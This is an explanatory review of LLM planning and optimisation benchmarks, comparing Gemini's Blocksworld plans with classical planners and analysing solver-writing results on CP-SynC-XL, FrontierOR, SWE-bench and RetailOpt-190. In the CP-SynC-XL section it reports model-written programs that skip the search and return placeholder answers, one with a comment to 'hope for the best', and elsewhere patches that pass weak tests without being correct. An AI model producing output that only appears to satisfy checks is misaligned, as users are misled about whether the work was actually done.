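Here $T$ is the set of targets and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$. Each covering block has to move once, and each move takes two actions. Each target also has to move once, except the one at the bottom of the goal tower, which can stay where it is. In the example with X and Y, the depths are 3 and 1, so the formula gives 2·3 + 2·1 + 2·(2 − 1) = 10. Setting Y on the table first adds two actions.

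The formula applies only when no two targets share a tower, because it would otherwise count some of the blocks above them twice. It matches the smallest Grand Challenge problem, which the paper prints in full. That problem has 50 blocks and two targets, one under seven blocks and the other under three, so the shortest plan takes 22 actions.

The formula doesn't match the High Towers series. It can only give an even number when there is a single target, but every optimum listed for the series is odd. A goal of holding the target would explain this, since lifting it takes one more action. The listed optimum is correct for at least the smallest problem, where a planner that guarantees shortest plans also found a five-action plan.

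### Gemini and the classical planners

Bohnet and colleagues ran two classical planners on the same problems. LAMA looks for any valid plan and then tries to shorten it. The other planner combines a search method called A\* with an estimate called LM-Cut, and any plan it returns is guaranteed to be optimal. Both had 60 seconds per problem. The appendix gives these results for Gemini and LAMA:

| Series | Problems | Gemini valid | Gemini optimal | LAMA valid | LAMA optimal |
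|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 174 | 61 | 43 | 24 | 15 |

In the Grand Challenge, Gemini found a shortest plan for each of the 15 smallest problems, while LAMA found none after the seventh, where it took 116 actions instead of 108. On a Harvest problem with 24 targets, LAMA needed 284 actions, while Gemini used the optimal 188. Gemini also found an optimal 766-action plan for 104 targets. The A\* planner ran out of time on every problem except the smallest one in High Towers, although according to the text it failed on all of them.

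These are impressive results for a model that writes its plan out in text. But the 60-second limit was short and applied only to the classical planners. LAMA keeps improving its plan until time runs out, so stopping it early can lead to longer plans as well as fewer solved tasks. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, allowed the same LAMA configuration 600 seconds, and Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. With 30 minutes, LAMA solved 28 of 45 Blocksworld tasks and Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. Gemini's lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on the short limit, but it was much smaller on those tasks. That comparison also counted any valid plan, however long.

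The problems also suit a solver that spots their structure, because in the three series without interleaved targets, uncovering every target and then stacking the targets in order gives an optimal plan. A short program written for these problems could do this, whereas LAMA and the A\* planner are general-purpose and have to search. These three series therefore measure whether Gemini can find the procedure and follow it for hundreds of steps without a mistake.

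In successful runs, the model used about 47 reasoning tokens (the pieces of text it generates before answering) per step of the optimal plan, however long the plan was. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the towers one step at a time.

Gemini's plans also come without a proof that they are the shortest possible. We know that 43 of them were optimal only because the benchmark supplies the optimum. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding shortest plans.

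### How often Gemini's plans were optimal

According to the paper's abstract, LLMs "track theoretical optimality limits with near-perfect precision". The results section reports that the success rate was about 58% for both Harvest series, and that Gemini solved only 21% of the standard Harvest problems optimally and 10% of the interleaved ones.

The appendix supports the 21% and 10% figures, but not the 58%. Gemini produced valid plans for 14 of 43 Harvest problems (33%) and 18 of 50 interleaved problems (36%).

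"Near-perfect" could still describe the valid plans. It fits High Towers and the Grand Challenge, where every valid plan was optimal. In Harvest, five of Gemini's 14 successful plans were longer than necessary, although according to the text they stay "strictly on the theoretical optimal bound". One was only two actions too long, three were 19% to 24% too long, and the worst took 456 actions when 268 would have been enough.

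The percentages of all problems also depend on where each series stops. The problems get harder until the model fails almost every time, so adding more large ones would lower the percentages and stopping earlier would raise them. The results by problem size are more informative. Gemini solved the five smallest Harvest problems optimally, then alternated between optimal plans, longer ones and failures, and produced no valid plan above 104 targets.

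With two targets in each tower, the simple procedure is no longer optimal. One target now lies on top of another, and a shortest plan moves it straight to its place in the goal tower while clearing the way to the one below. This requires the planner to coordinate the order of moves across towers. Gemini found optimal plans for two, four and six towers, and later for 28 and 72. Its other 13 valid plans were 20% to 46% too long, and most were between 25% and 35%. For eight towers it used 110 actions instead of 84, which is 13 unnecessary block moves for 16 targets. Setting most of the targets on the table first would produce about that many extra moves.

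LAMA matched Gemini on the three smallest problems and found the optimal plans for eight and ten towers, which Gemini missed. This contradicts the claim in the text that LAMA's plans are consistently less efficient than Gemini's. From 12 towers onwards, however, LAMA's plans were far longer than Gemini's, and from 22 it found none.

The optimal plan length for this series comes from an adapted formula that doesn't fit the paper's description of the problems. According to the paper, the goal tower starts with the deeper target from every tower. A planner would then have to put each upper target on the table temporarily, and the formula doesn't count those extra moves. However, LAMA found valid plans of exactly the formula's length for up to ten towers, so the formula is probably right and the described order wrong.

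A user who ran VAL on all 174 of Gemini's plans would catch the 113 invalid ones but miss the 18 valid plans with wasted steps, 13 of which come from the interleaved series. Checking only the length would be worse, because at least 15 of the invalid plans had the optimal number of actions and would be counted as optimal.

Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or towers, to test whether Gemini relied on familiarity with Blocksworld. It did about as well on High Towers and found 14 optimal plans in the Grand Challenge instead of 16. In Harvest, seven of its valid plans were exactly two actions longer than optimal because of one unnecessary move. An extra move matters less in longer plans, since the gap was 6% on the smallest of these problems and 0.3% on the largest.

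### Why an October 2026 test found mostly invalid plans

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They tested four models on 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, from five domains including Blocksworld. The models read a prose description of each task, while a hidden PDDL version determined whether each action was possible. In the offline tests, a model had to write out a complete plan. In the online tests, it acted one step at a time through tools, and a single impossible action ended the run.

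| Success on solvable tasks | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of model and method | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Average over all models and methods | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Average for Blocksworld | 30.2% | 7.3% |

Most failed plans violated a precondition, for example by lifting a block that had another on top. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action. A smaller share contained only allowed actions but did not reach the goal.

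The models are a more likely cause of the difference from the DeepMind study than the size of the problems. The solvable Blocksworld tasks here need only 4 to 14 actions, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote a valid High Towers plan of 619 actions. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of which is a reasoning model. They chose these because the prompting methods under test were designed for non-reasoning models, and they add that models trained for long reasoning may behave differently.

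Corrêa and colleagues showed how large that effect can be by giving several generations of models the same prompt and tasks. GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 3 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks, and GPT-5 solved 21. Across all eight domains, GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Within the October test, average offline success varied more between models (17% to 61%) than between prompting methods (28% to 48%).

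The tasks and set-up also differ. The October models were given no solved example and had to extract the rules from prose. They also faced less uniform tasks, such as assigning patients to hospital beds that may need cleaning first. Wording alone can matter a good deal. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the terms that describe the state of a Blocksworld problem without changing its structure, and an LLM's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The October test also capped offline answers at 4,096 tokens, but this probably made little difference in Blocksworld, where the plans are short.

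The online results depended more on how the agents behaved. Every model did worse online than offline, even though acting online was never harder, because an agent could have read the task, worked out a full plan and then carried it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The models rarely noticed when a task was impossible, doing so in 22 of 240 offline runs and 10 of 120 online runs. The DeepMind series have no impossible tasks, so they can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would be better at noticing them.

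The October test does agree with the DeepMind study that most, but not all, valid plans have the optimal length. The share was 83% in the October test and 70% for Gemini 3 Pro across the DeepMind study's four series. In Kumar and Cohen's *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (2026), which tested routes through a small grid, the best method reached the goal in 89% of cases and did so by a shortest route in 77%.

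These shares are much higher than in ConstraintBench, where fewer than half of the best model's feasible plans were optimal. They partly reflect which tasks the models solved, since short and repetitive tasks leave little room for unnecessary steps. Gemini's interleaved problems are closer to the facility-location tasks in ConstraintBench, because a good plan has to coordinate many choices at once. Only five of Gemini's 18 valid plans for the interleaved problems were optimal.

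## Search programs written by language models: CP-SynC-XL and FrontierOR

An LLM can write a program that searches for a plan instead of writing the plan itself. The program can compare far more options than the model could work through in text, and the user can rerun it when the numbers change.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark they released in May 2026 to compare search programs with solver formulations. It has 100 combinatorial problems, in which the answer is one of a finite but usually enormous number of combinations. In 42 of them, the task is to find the best solution, such as the cheapest set of warehouses. The other 58, which include number puzzles, have no objective, so any solution that satisfies the constraints is correct. Each problem has a description in words and a set of instances (different data for the same problem). The benchmark has 4,577 instances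 in total.

GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote a program for every problem in three formats. In plain Python, the LLM had to design the search itself. In the OR-Tools format, the LLM defined the variables, constraints and any objective in Python, and CP-SAT, a solver in Google's OR-Tools package, searched for a solution. In the MiniZinc format, the LLM defined them in MiniZinc, a language made for that purpose, and CP-SAT again did the search.

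Before scoring a program, the test system tried it on a small instance and a medium-sized one. If it crashed, took too long or returned output in the wrong format, the LLM could revise it up to four times. These trials didn't check whether the answers were right.

### Answers provided and answers correct

Wang and colleagues count an answer as *provided* if the program returns it in the required format within 256 seconds. A provided answer is *correct* if the reference verifier accepts it. The verifier accepts an answer only if it satisfies every constraint and, when the problem has an objective, is optimal. *Fidelity* is the share of provided answers that are correct.

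GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs answered 78.1% of instances and were correct on 63.4%, so their fidelity was 63.4 / 78.1 = 81.2%. Nearly one in five answers had the right format but was wrong. On the other 21.9% of instances, the programs gave no usable answer, a failure the user can at least see.

| Model | Format | Provided | Correct | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Plain Python | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
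| GPT-5.3-Codex | OR-Tools | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | MiniZinc | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plain Python | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OR-Tools | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniZinc | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Plain Python | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | OR-Tools | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniZinc | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |

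OR-Tools programs solved the most instances for every model, and MiniZinc programs had the highest fidelity. The share of instances solved correctly matters more when choosing a format in advance, while fidelity matters more when deciding whether to trust an answer already obtained.

Comparing fidelity between formats is risky, however, because each figure covers only the instances on which that format gave an answer. Comparisons of average quality in ConstraintBench have the same problem. MiniZinc's lead is also uncertain. According to the table, 7.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's MiniZinc answers were wrong, but an appendix to the paper gives 12.5%, which would make MiniZinc worse than OR-Tools.

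The scores cover 2,565 of the 4,577 instances. Wang and colleagues left out those the reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds, so the results apply to problems a solver can finish fairly quickly.

### Five possible outcomes

Wang and colleagues sort each run of a program into one of five outcomes. A *correct* answer passes the verifier. A *suboptimal* answer satisfies the constraints but is worse than the optimum. *UNSAT* (unsatisfiable) means the returned answer is infeasible, although the instance does have a solution. The verifier fixed the returned values in the reference formulation and found that no solution contains them. *Invalid* covers the remaining rejected answers, typically ones that break a constraint in a problem without an objective. *No solution* means the program returned nothing usable in time, nearly always because it was still running after 256 seconds.

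These are the shares for the two stronger models:

| Outcome | GPT-5.3-Codex, plain Python | GPT-5.3-Codex, OR-Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro, OR-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.4% | 70.2% | 60.6% | 71.6% |
| Suboptimal | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| UNSAT | 12.1% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| Invalid | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| No solution | 21.9% | 21.4% | 29.2% | 18.4% |

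The paper's figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 are inconsistent. An appendix gives 469 wrong answers from the model's OR-Tools programs, while the main results imply about 215.

Suboptimal answers come mostly from plain Python because of how each kind of program stops. When CP-SAT finishes, it has proved that its formulation has no better solution, and when it runs out of time, the program normally returns nothing. A hand-written search stops where the LLM specified, perhaps after a fixed number of steps, and returns the best plan so far. In one problem, the goal is to number the nodes of a network around a circle so that linked nodes get numbers close together. Several plain Python programs returned the first feasible numbering they found.

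Wang and colleagues go too far in describing suboptimal answers as essentially absent from solver-backed programs. Their appendix lists 87 from OR-Tools programs, 68 of them from DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 170 from plain Python. A solver-backed program gives a suboptimal answer when its formulation rules out the true optimum, as happens with the guess that the depot firm's costs must be at least 250.

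Infeasible answers are far more common than suboptimal ones in both formats. In plain Python, some come from programs that return a fallback answer instead of searching. In one problem, a set of squares must be packed into a larger square without overlap. When there were more than 34 squares, or the large square was wider than 90 units, GPT-5.3-Codex's program skipped the search and put every square in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chessboard puzzle, with a comment in the code to "hope for the best". Wang and colleagues estimate that bugs and shortcuts in the search caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 29% of Gemini's.

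A checker with the right constraints would catch the overlapping squares, but it would accept the 55 suboptimal answers from GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python programs. Suboptimal answers look rare partly because 58 of the 100 problems have no objective, so their answers can't be suboptimal.

### How solver-backed programs misread problems

The twelve problems that Wang and colleagues examined for mistranslations account for 750 of the 837 UNSAT cases in the OR-Tools format. They sorted these cases into four kinds:

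| Mistranslation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a constraint from a long description | 38% | Encoding seven of nine stated rules |
| Using a different output convention from the verifier | 36% | Listing an unmatched patient as their own match |
| Recalling a familiar problem instead of the one described | 16% | Visiting every city when the traveller may skip some |
| Misreading a special value in the data | 10% | Treating a fuel cost of 0 as "no road" instead of "free" |

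The example about cities comes from a problem in which a buyer has to collect a list of products as cheaply as possible, counting both prices and travel. The buyer may skip cities where they don't need anything. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote, in essence:

```
arcs = [(i, j, x[i, j]) for i, j in x]  # possible trips between cities
model.AddCircuit(arcs)                  # a single loop through all of them
```

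`AddCircuit` is the usual tool for the travelling salesperson problem, where the traveller must visit every city. To let the buyer skip a city, the program must add an arc from that city to itself, which marks it as "not visited". DeepSeek-V3.2 made the same mistake.

This error doesn't fully explain the UNSAT verdict. The description allows the buyer to skip cities but doesn't require it, so a tour of every city should be feasible but too expensive. Wang and colleagues say that an extra restriction leads to a suboptimal answer or none at all. They attribute half of the failures on this problem to a second error, a missing link between what the buyer purchases and where they go, which could make the answer infeasible. The same doubt applies to the fuel example, because banning free roads is also an extra restriction. The shares are therefore a rough guide to the causes.

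The 36% for output conventions may reflect the benchmark more than the models. In a kidney-exchange problem, all three LLMs marked an unmatched patient-donor pair by listing it as its own successor, and the verifier rejected that notation. Since the three models made the same choice independently, the problem description probably left the convention open. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 214 wrong OR-Tools answers, 51 come from problems of this type. If all 51 were right apart from notation, counting them as correct would raise its fidelity from 89.3% to about 92%.

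A missing constraint is a more serious fault because it causes a silent failure. The trial runs gave the LLM no error message to act on. Only comparing the program with the reference formulation revealed the mistake here, and most users don't have a reference formulation.

### Asking for speed as well

The results so far come from a prompt that asked only for a correct program. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that also asked for efficiency. It suggested tighter bounds, extra constraints and heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide or shorten a search. The share of correct answers changed as follows:

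| Model | Plain Python | OR-Tools | MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% → 63.0% | 70.2% → 71.1% | 52.2% → 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% → 64.0% | 71.6% → 72.2% | 54.4% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% → 29.5% | 43.9% → 36.5% | 30.0% → 26.9% |

The harm was concentrated in DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the three models. Its plain Python programs answered 56.8% of instances instead of 47.8%, but nearly all of the additional answers were wrong, and fidelity fell from 60.9% to 51.9%.

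The request also did little to speed up the programs. In plain Python and OR-Tools, the median running time hardly changed, and between 40% and 63% of the instances that both versions solved took longer with the new prompt. MiniZinc programs sped up somewhat more.

Wang and colleagues compared the programs written under the two prompts and named the recurring pattern the *heuristic trap*: asked for speed, an LLM adds unproven bounds, an incomplete search or needlessly complicated constraints. The clearest unproven bound is in a bus-scheduling problem, where the task is to cover all the driving work with as few shifts as possible. The data include a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex's original MiniZinc program let the number vary and minimised it:

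```
var min_num_shifts..num_shifts: total_shifts;
solve minimize total_shifts;
```

Its faster version assumed that the lower bound was the answer:

```
var min_num_shifts..min_num_shifts: total_shifts;
solve satisfy;
```

A lower bound of 10 shifts means that nine can't be enough, but the true minimum may be 12. In that case the new formulation has no solution. The share of instances solved correctly fell from 75% to 8.3%.

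In another problem, the program has to fill a grid with numbers so that the totals of its rows, columns and diagonals are all different and consecutive. GPT-5.3-Codex's original Python program tried every arrangement of small grids and used random swaps for larger ones. The version written for speed dropped the exhaustive search. It also chose 85% of its swaps from lines with duplicate or extreme totals, which improves a grid quickly at first but can trap the search in arrangements that no single swap improves. The share of grids solved correctly fell from 82.6% to 8.7%.

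Another of the paper's examples of an unproven bound is probably valid. A printer has to produce several designs on sheets with a fixed number of slots. GPT-5.3-Codex limited the copies of each design to that design's demand plus the total surplus. Wang and colleagues call this an unstated assumption that fails on some instances. Suppose 20 sheets with four slots each give 80 copies, and the designs need 30, 20 and 10. The surplus is 20, so the limit for the first design is 50. The other two designs need at least 30 copies, so the first can't exceed 50 anyway. The limit therefore excludes no valid solution, provided that the printer fills every slot and meets every demand. Correctness on this problem fell from 100% to 43%, but a more likely cause is that the same rewrite also replaced the solver's own minimisation with a series of separate searches.

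The same kind of change affected the models differently. In OR-Tools programs that showed signs of an unverified bound, correctness rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex and fell by 6.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. According to Wang and colleagues, the bounds that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote were usually true, while those from DeepSeek-V3.2 were more often wrong. But both of the collapses described above came from GPT-5.3-Codex, so its average gain doesn't show that an unverified bound is safe for a particular problem.

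The prompt was partly responsible because, for plain Python, it instructed the models to use heuristics whenever possible and to avoid exhaustive search as the main approach. A prompt that asked for speed but required a proof of optimality might have reduced the problem.

### Testing a faster formulation against the original

LLMs can speed up a search more safely if a program tests each change. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) gave an LLM a working formulation and asked for faster versions. Their test runs each new formulation for a limited time, fixes its answer in the original formulation, and uses a solver to check that the original allows it. The test then compares the objective values the two formulations reached in the same time.

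On 15 optimisation problems, the LLM's chosen version found a better solution than the original in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons and a worse one in 281. None of its answers violated the original formulation. Voboril and Szeider had removed one common kind of speed-up from the originals to leave room for improvement, so the gains would probably be smaller on formulations that an expert had already tuned.

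Testing mattered more than having the LLM diagnose its own mistakes. When the LLM wrote a single new version without testing it, the version was invalid for four of the 15 problems and beat the original on 64 of 150 instances. Writing five versions independently and keeping the best one that passed the test raised the number of wins to 101. The full procedure, in which the LLM saw the test results and repaired its work, averaged 102.8 wins.

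In one rejected attempt, the task was to choose a fixed number of items so that the total distance between all chosen pairs is as large as possible. The formulation has a variable for each pair, which should be 1 if both items are chosen and 0 otherwise. The LLM removed the constraint that forces the variable to 1 when both items are chosen, arguing that maximising the total would do so anyway. That is true of an optimal solution, but a solver that runs out of time may return a solution where two items are chosen and their pair variable is still 0. The reported total is then too low, and the solution violates the original formulation.

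The test can miss a formulation that excludes the optimum, and Voboril and Szeider acknowledge that a guarantee of preserving the optimum would be a useful addition. The original depot formulation would allow the 320 plan that results from the guess about costs, so only comparing 320 with the original's 220 could expose the problem. But Voboril and Szeider deliberately chose instances that the original could not solve to optimality in time, and on those a formulation that excludes the optimum can still do better than the original.

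### FrontierOR's larger problems

CP-SynC-XL's results leave out instances that its reference solver couldn't settle in about four minutes. *FrontierOR*, also from May 2026, focuses on much larger instances. Its 180 tasks come from published operations research papers. Each task has five large instances, with a median of roughly 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. The LLM reads a description in words and writes a complete Python program. The program may call Gurobi and has one hour on a single processor core. It must first solve a tiny instance to within 10% of the optimum.

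The benchmark runs its own expert-checked Gurobi program on the same instances for up to an hour and uses the result as the reference. It then reports three shares of all large instances, each stricter than the one before:

- **Feasibility:** the program returns a solution that satisfies every constraint.
- **Solution quality:** the solution is also at most 1% worse than Gurobi's.
- **Quality-time efficiency:** the program also took no longer than Gurobi.

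The current version of the paper tests twelve models, including these six:

| Model | Feasible | Within 1% | Within 1% and no slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34% | 29% | 22% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 9% | 8% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5's programs failed to produce a feasible plan on 31% of instances, and on another 9% the plan was feasible but more than 1% worse than Gurobi's. On a further 21% the plan was good enough but took longer to find. A user who only checks constraints would therefore accept a plan more than 1% worse than Gurobi's in about one in eight feasible cases, or about one in four with Claude Opus 4.6.

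One task is to find a round trip that collects as much prize money as possible within a travel limit. Both Claude models returned feasible trips on all five 500-location instances, using about an hour on each. Claude Opus 4.6 relied on rules of thumb and small improvements, and its trips collected between 6.83% and 20.43% less than the reference. Claude Fable 5 used a similar method only to find a starting trip, then used Gurobi to improve it. The resulting trips fell short of the reference by less than 0.01%.

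The speed requirement depends heavily on how long Gurobi takes. If Gurobi takes 10 seconds, a program that finds the same plan in 20 seconds fails, although few users would mind the difference. On the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, Gurobi usually runs for the full hour, so almost any program that matches its quality also meets the speed requirement. That is why Claude Fable 5 scored higher on the hard tasks (51%) than on the whole set (39%).

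### What a gap means when nobody knows the optimum

For 471 of the 900 large instances, Gurobi ran out of time before proving its solution optimal, so the reference is only the best plan it had found. FrontierOR calculates the gap with the same formula as ConstraintBench, but uses this plan's objective value in place of the optimum. A negative gap means the LLM's program found a better plan than Gurobi did.

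Gurobi also reports how far its best plan might be from the optimum, and the median across these 471 instances was 24.3%. Suppose Gurobi finds a plan costing 100 and proves that no plan can cost less than 75.7. A program whose plan costs 101 has a gap of 1% and passes the quality test, but if the optimum is 75.7, that plan costs 33% more than necessary. A plan costing 80 would have a gap of −20% and might still not be optimal.

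When costs are positive, the measured gap is never larger than the true one, because the optimum can't cost more than Gurobi's plan. The difference between the two gaps is unknown, and may be zero, since Gurobi may have found an optimal plan without proving it optimal. A passing score therefore means that the program did about as well as Gurobi did in an hour, but it doesn't prove that the program's plan is optimal.

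FrontierOR also uses a harder standard, reimplementations of the specialised algorithms from its 180 source papers. Against these, Claude Fable 5's score for quality alone fell only slightly, from 60% to 58%, but its score for quality and speed together fell from 39% to 22%. Its programs found plans about as good as the specialised algorithms did, but often took longer.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

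The original results on the *FrontierOR* project page covered seven models, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for quality and speed together, at 31%. The later 39% comes from a newer model, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% in the revised paper. GPT-5.3-Codex's feasibility was at least 60% in the original results but 47% in the revision, so the tests or the procedure must have changed too, and the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

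All of these scores come from programs that the LLM wrote in one attempt and could revise only to fix crashes. The researchers also let search systems improve the programs for the 50 hardest tasks, using GPT-5.6-Sol to write up to 20 new versions of each program. The systems tested each version on one instance and reported any broken constraints and the gap to Gurobi. On the other four instances, the best system raised the share of feasible answers from 65% to 96% and the share that also passed the quality and speed checks from 51% to 78%.

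Feedback improved feasibility more than quality. The share of answers that were feasible but more than 1% worse than the reference rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, because some programs that had failed outright now returned mediocre plans. Success on one instance did not always carry over to others. Scores fell on seven of the 50 tasks, and on one of them the new program returned a plan that exceeded a resource limit.

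GPT-5.6-Sol's 34% feasibility in a single attempt also understates what it can do on cleaner problems. Besides giving it single instances, Baek had it write an algorithm for each class of problem from only the general description and the ranges of the numbers. These algorithms matched or beat the best published methods on almost all test instances. But the model again had a sandbox and well-specified problems, whereas many FrontierOR tasks have long lists of operating rules.

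Translating the problem correctly is not enough to solve FrontierOR's tasks. FrontierOR gave five strong models the correct mathematical formulation for 50 tasks, and average feasibility went from 49% to 46% while the share within 1% went from 40% to 41%. The models still had to design a method that worked at the problem's size.

Wang and colleagues' advice to let the LLM write the formulation and leave the search to a solver suits the instances they kept, which a solver could settle within minutes. But on more than half of FrontierOR's large instances, an hour of Gurobi wasn't enough to prove an optimum, and a program that exploits the problem's structure can find a better plan. LLaMA-4-Maverick almost always passed the whole problem to Gurobi and scored lowest, while the strongest models more often combined methods. This doesn't prove that combining methods caused the higher scores, since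 the stronger models also made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

### Weak tests for ordinary software

Software tests have the same limits as constraint checks. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, an AI agent changes a program's code to resolve a reported issue, and the change (a patch) counts as correct if it passes tests that the agent can't see. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests and reran 11,041 patches that had passed, from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test only used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025),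 an earlier study of three agents, estimated that 11% of accepted patches were wrong. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu and colleagues had to correct their own new tests because they required details of one particular solution. Some of the original tests have the same fault. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two LLMs to look for tests that require something the task never states, and flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks. After they relaxed those tests, 61% of 2,186 previously rejected patches passed, although some of these may be wrong in ways that the relaxed tests no longer catch.

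## Solver code that runs but encodes the wrong problem: RetailOpt-190

In CP-SynC-XL, most wrong answers from solver-backed programs came from mistranslated problems. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of silent failure on RetailOpt-190, a benchmark of 190 problems released in February 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that ran and returned a feasible solution for 91.1% of the problems, but the objective value matched the reference for only one (0.5%).

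In each problem, a retailer must decide how much of each product to order, and when, to minimise total cost. The standard version has three products, five distribution centres and 20 periods. Products expire, storage is limited, and the retailer pays for purchases, stock carried into the next period, stock thrown away and lost sales. Lian and colleagues made 38 variants, for example by adding minimum orders, customer returns or transfers between centres, and gave each variant five sets of numbers. A model that always misreads one variant therefore fails five problems.

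The LLM receives a description with all the data and writes a Gurobi program. An answer counts as correct if its objective value is within 0.01% of that of a formulation Lian and colleagues wrote by hand. They also report results under a looser 1% standard. For the 20 problems with whole-number ordering rules, both standards use 1%, although one appendix gives 10%. On those problems, the reference solver could stop at a 1% optimality gap or after 60 seconds, so the reference value may not be optimal.

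| Model | Ran and feasible | Within 0.01% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ReLoop | 97.4% | 5.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with ReLoop | 100.0% | 31.1% | 35.3% |

ReLoop is a method for prompting, checking and repairing the code. With it, Claude produced 16 more correct programs, but the number that ran and were wrong also rose, from 94 to 131. With or without ReLoop, 69% of the running programs were wrong. Someone who relies on crashes to spot bad programs would be worse off with ReLoop, because none of the programs crashed. Both models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

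### Do the prompts match the reference?

Lian and colleagues report that LLMs often charge a holding cost on unsold stock that is about to expire. In their formulation, only unsold stock with at least two periods of life left incurs this cost. Unsold stock in its last period is discarded and incurs a waste cost instead.

Suppose 30 units are left at the end of a week and 10 of them are expiring. At the benchmark's prices for its basic product, holding costs 1 per unit and waste costs 2. The reference applies the holding cost only to the 20 units that aren't expiring, for a total of 20 + 20 = 40. The faulty program applies it to all 30, for a total of 30 + 20 = 50. If the whole plan costs 80,000, the strict tolerance is 8, so this difference of 10 is enough for the program to fail.

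The mistake often has no effect on the score, however. The program is given all future demand, so the best plan normally wastes nothing, and the two versions then give the same total. The totals differ when some waste is unavoidable, for example because the retailer has to order at least 300 units at a time. Other errors probably account for more of the failures. In the benchmark's pilot tests, four leading LLMs got the direction of substitution wrong about 35% of the time. The description lets premium stock serve customers who wanted the basic product, but the faulty programs let basic stock serve customers who wanted the premium one.

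Charging for storage until disposal is also reasonable, so the prompt needs to state which convention to use. According to a table in the paper, the prompts deliberately omit the objective formula and the constraint equations. But the one prompt printed in the paper includes key equations, with instructions to implement them exactly, and limits the holding cost to stock with two or more periods of shelf life left. On that problem, at least, a model that charges for holding expiring stock has not followed the prompt.

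The same prompt also differs from the printed reference formulation by giving each distribution centre a fixed share of whatever the retailer produces, whereas the reference lets the retailer decide how much each centre gets. With plenty of storage, this makes no difference to the optimal cost, because demand follows the same pattern everywhere. But suppose two centres each have demand for 50 units and one has room for only 10. If each centre must get half the stock, the retailer can sell only 20 units, 10 from each centre, whereas the reference allows it to sell 60 by sending 10 to one and 50 to the other. A program that followed the prompt would then report a higher cost than the reference and be marked wrong.

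This mismatch could have affected the results. No model solved any of the 40 problems in two of the benchmark's eight groups, resource constraints and feasibility stress. Six of the eight variants in those groups tighten storage. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because one of the other two variants has practically unlimited storage and every model failed that too. In the basic group, where storage is ample, Claude solved 55% of the problems without ReLoop and 95% with it. Until someone compares all the prompts with the reference program, the benchmark's silent-failure rates are best read as rates of disagreement with that program.

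### Changing a number and solving again

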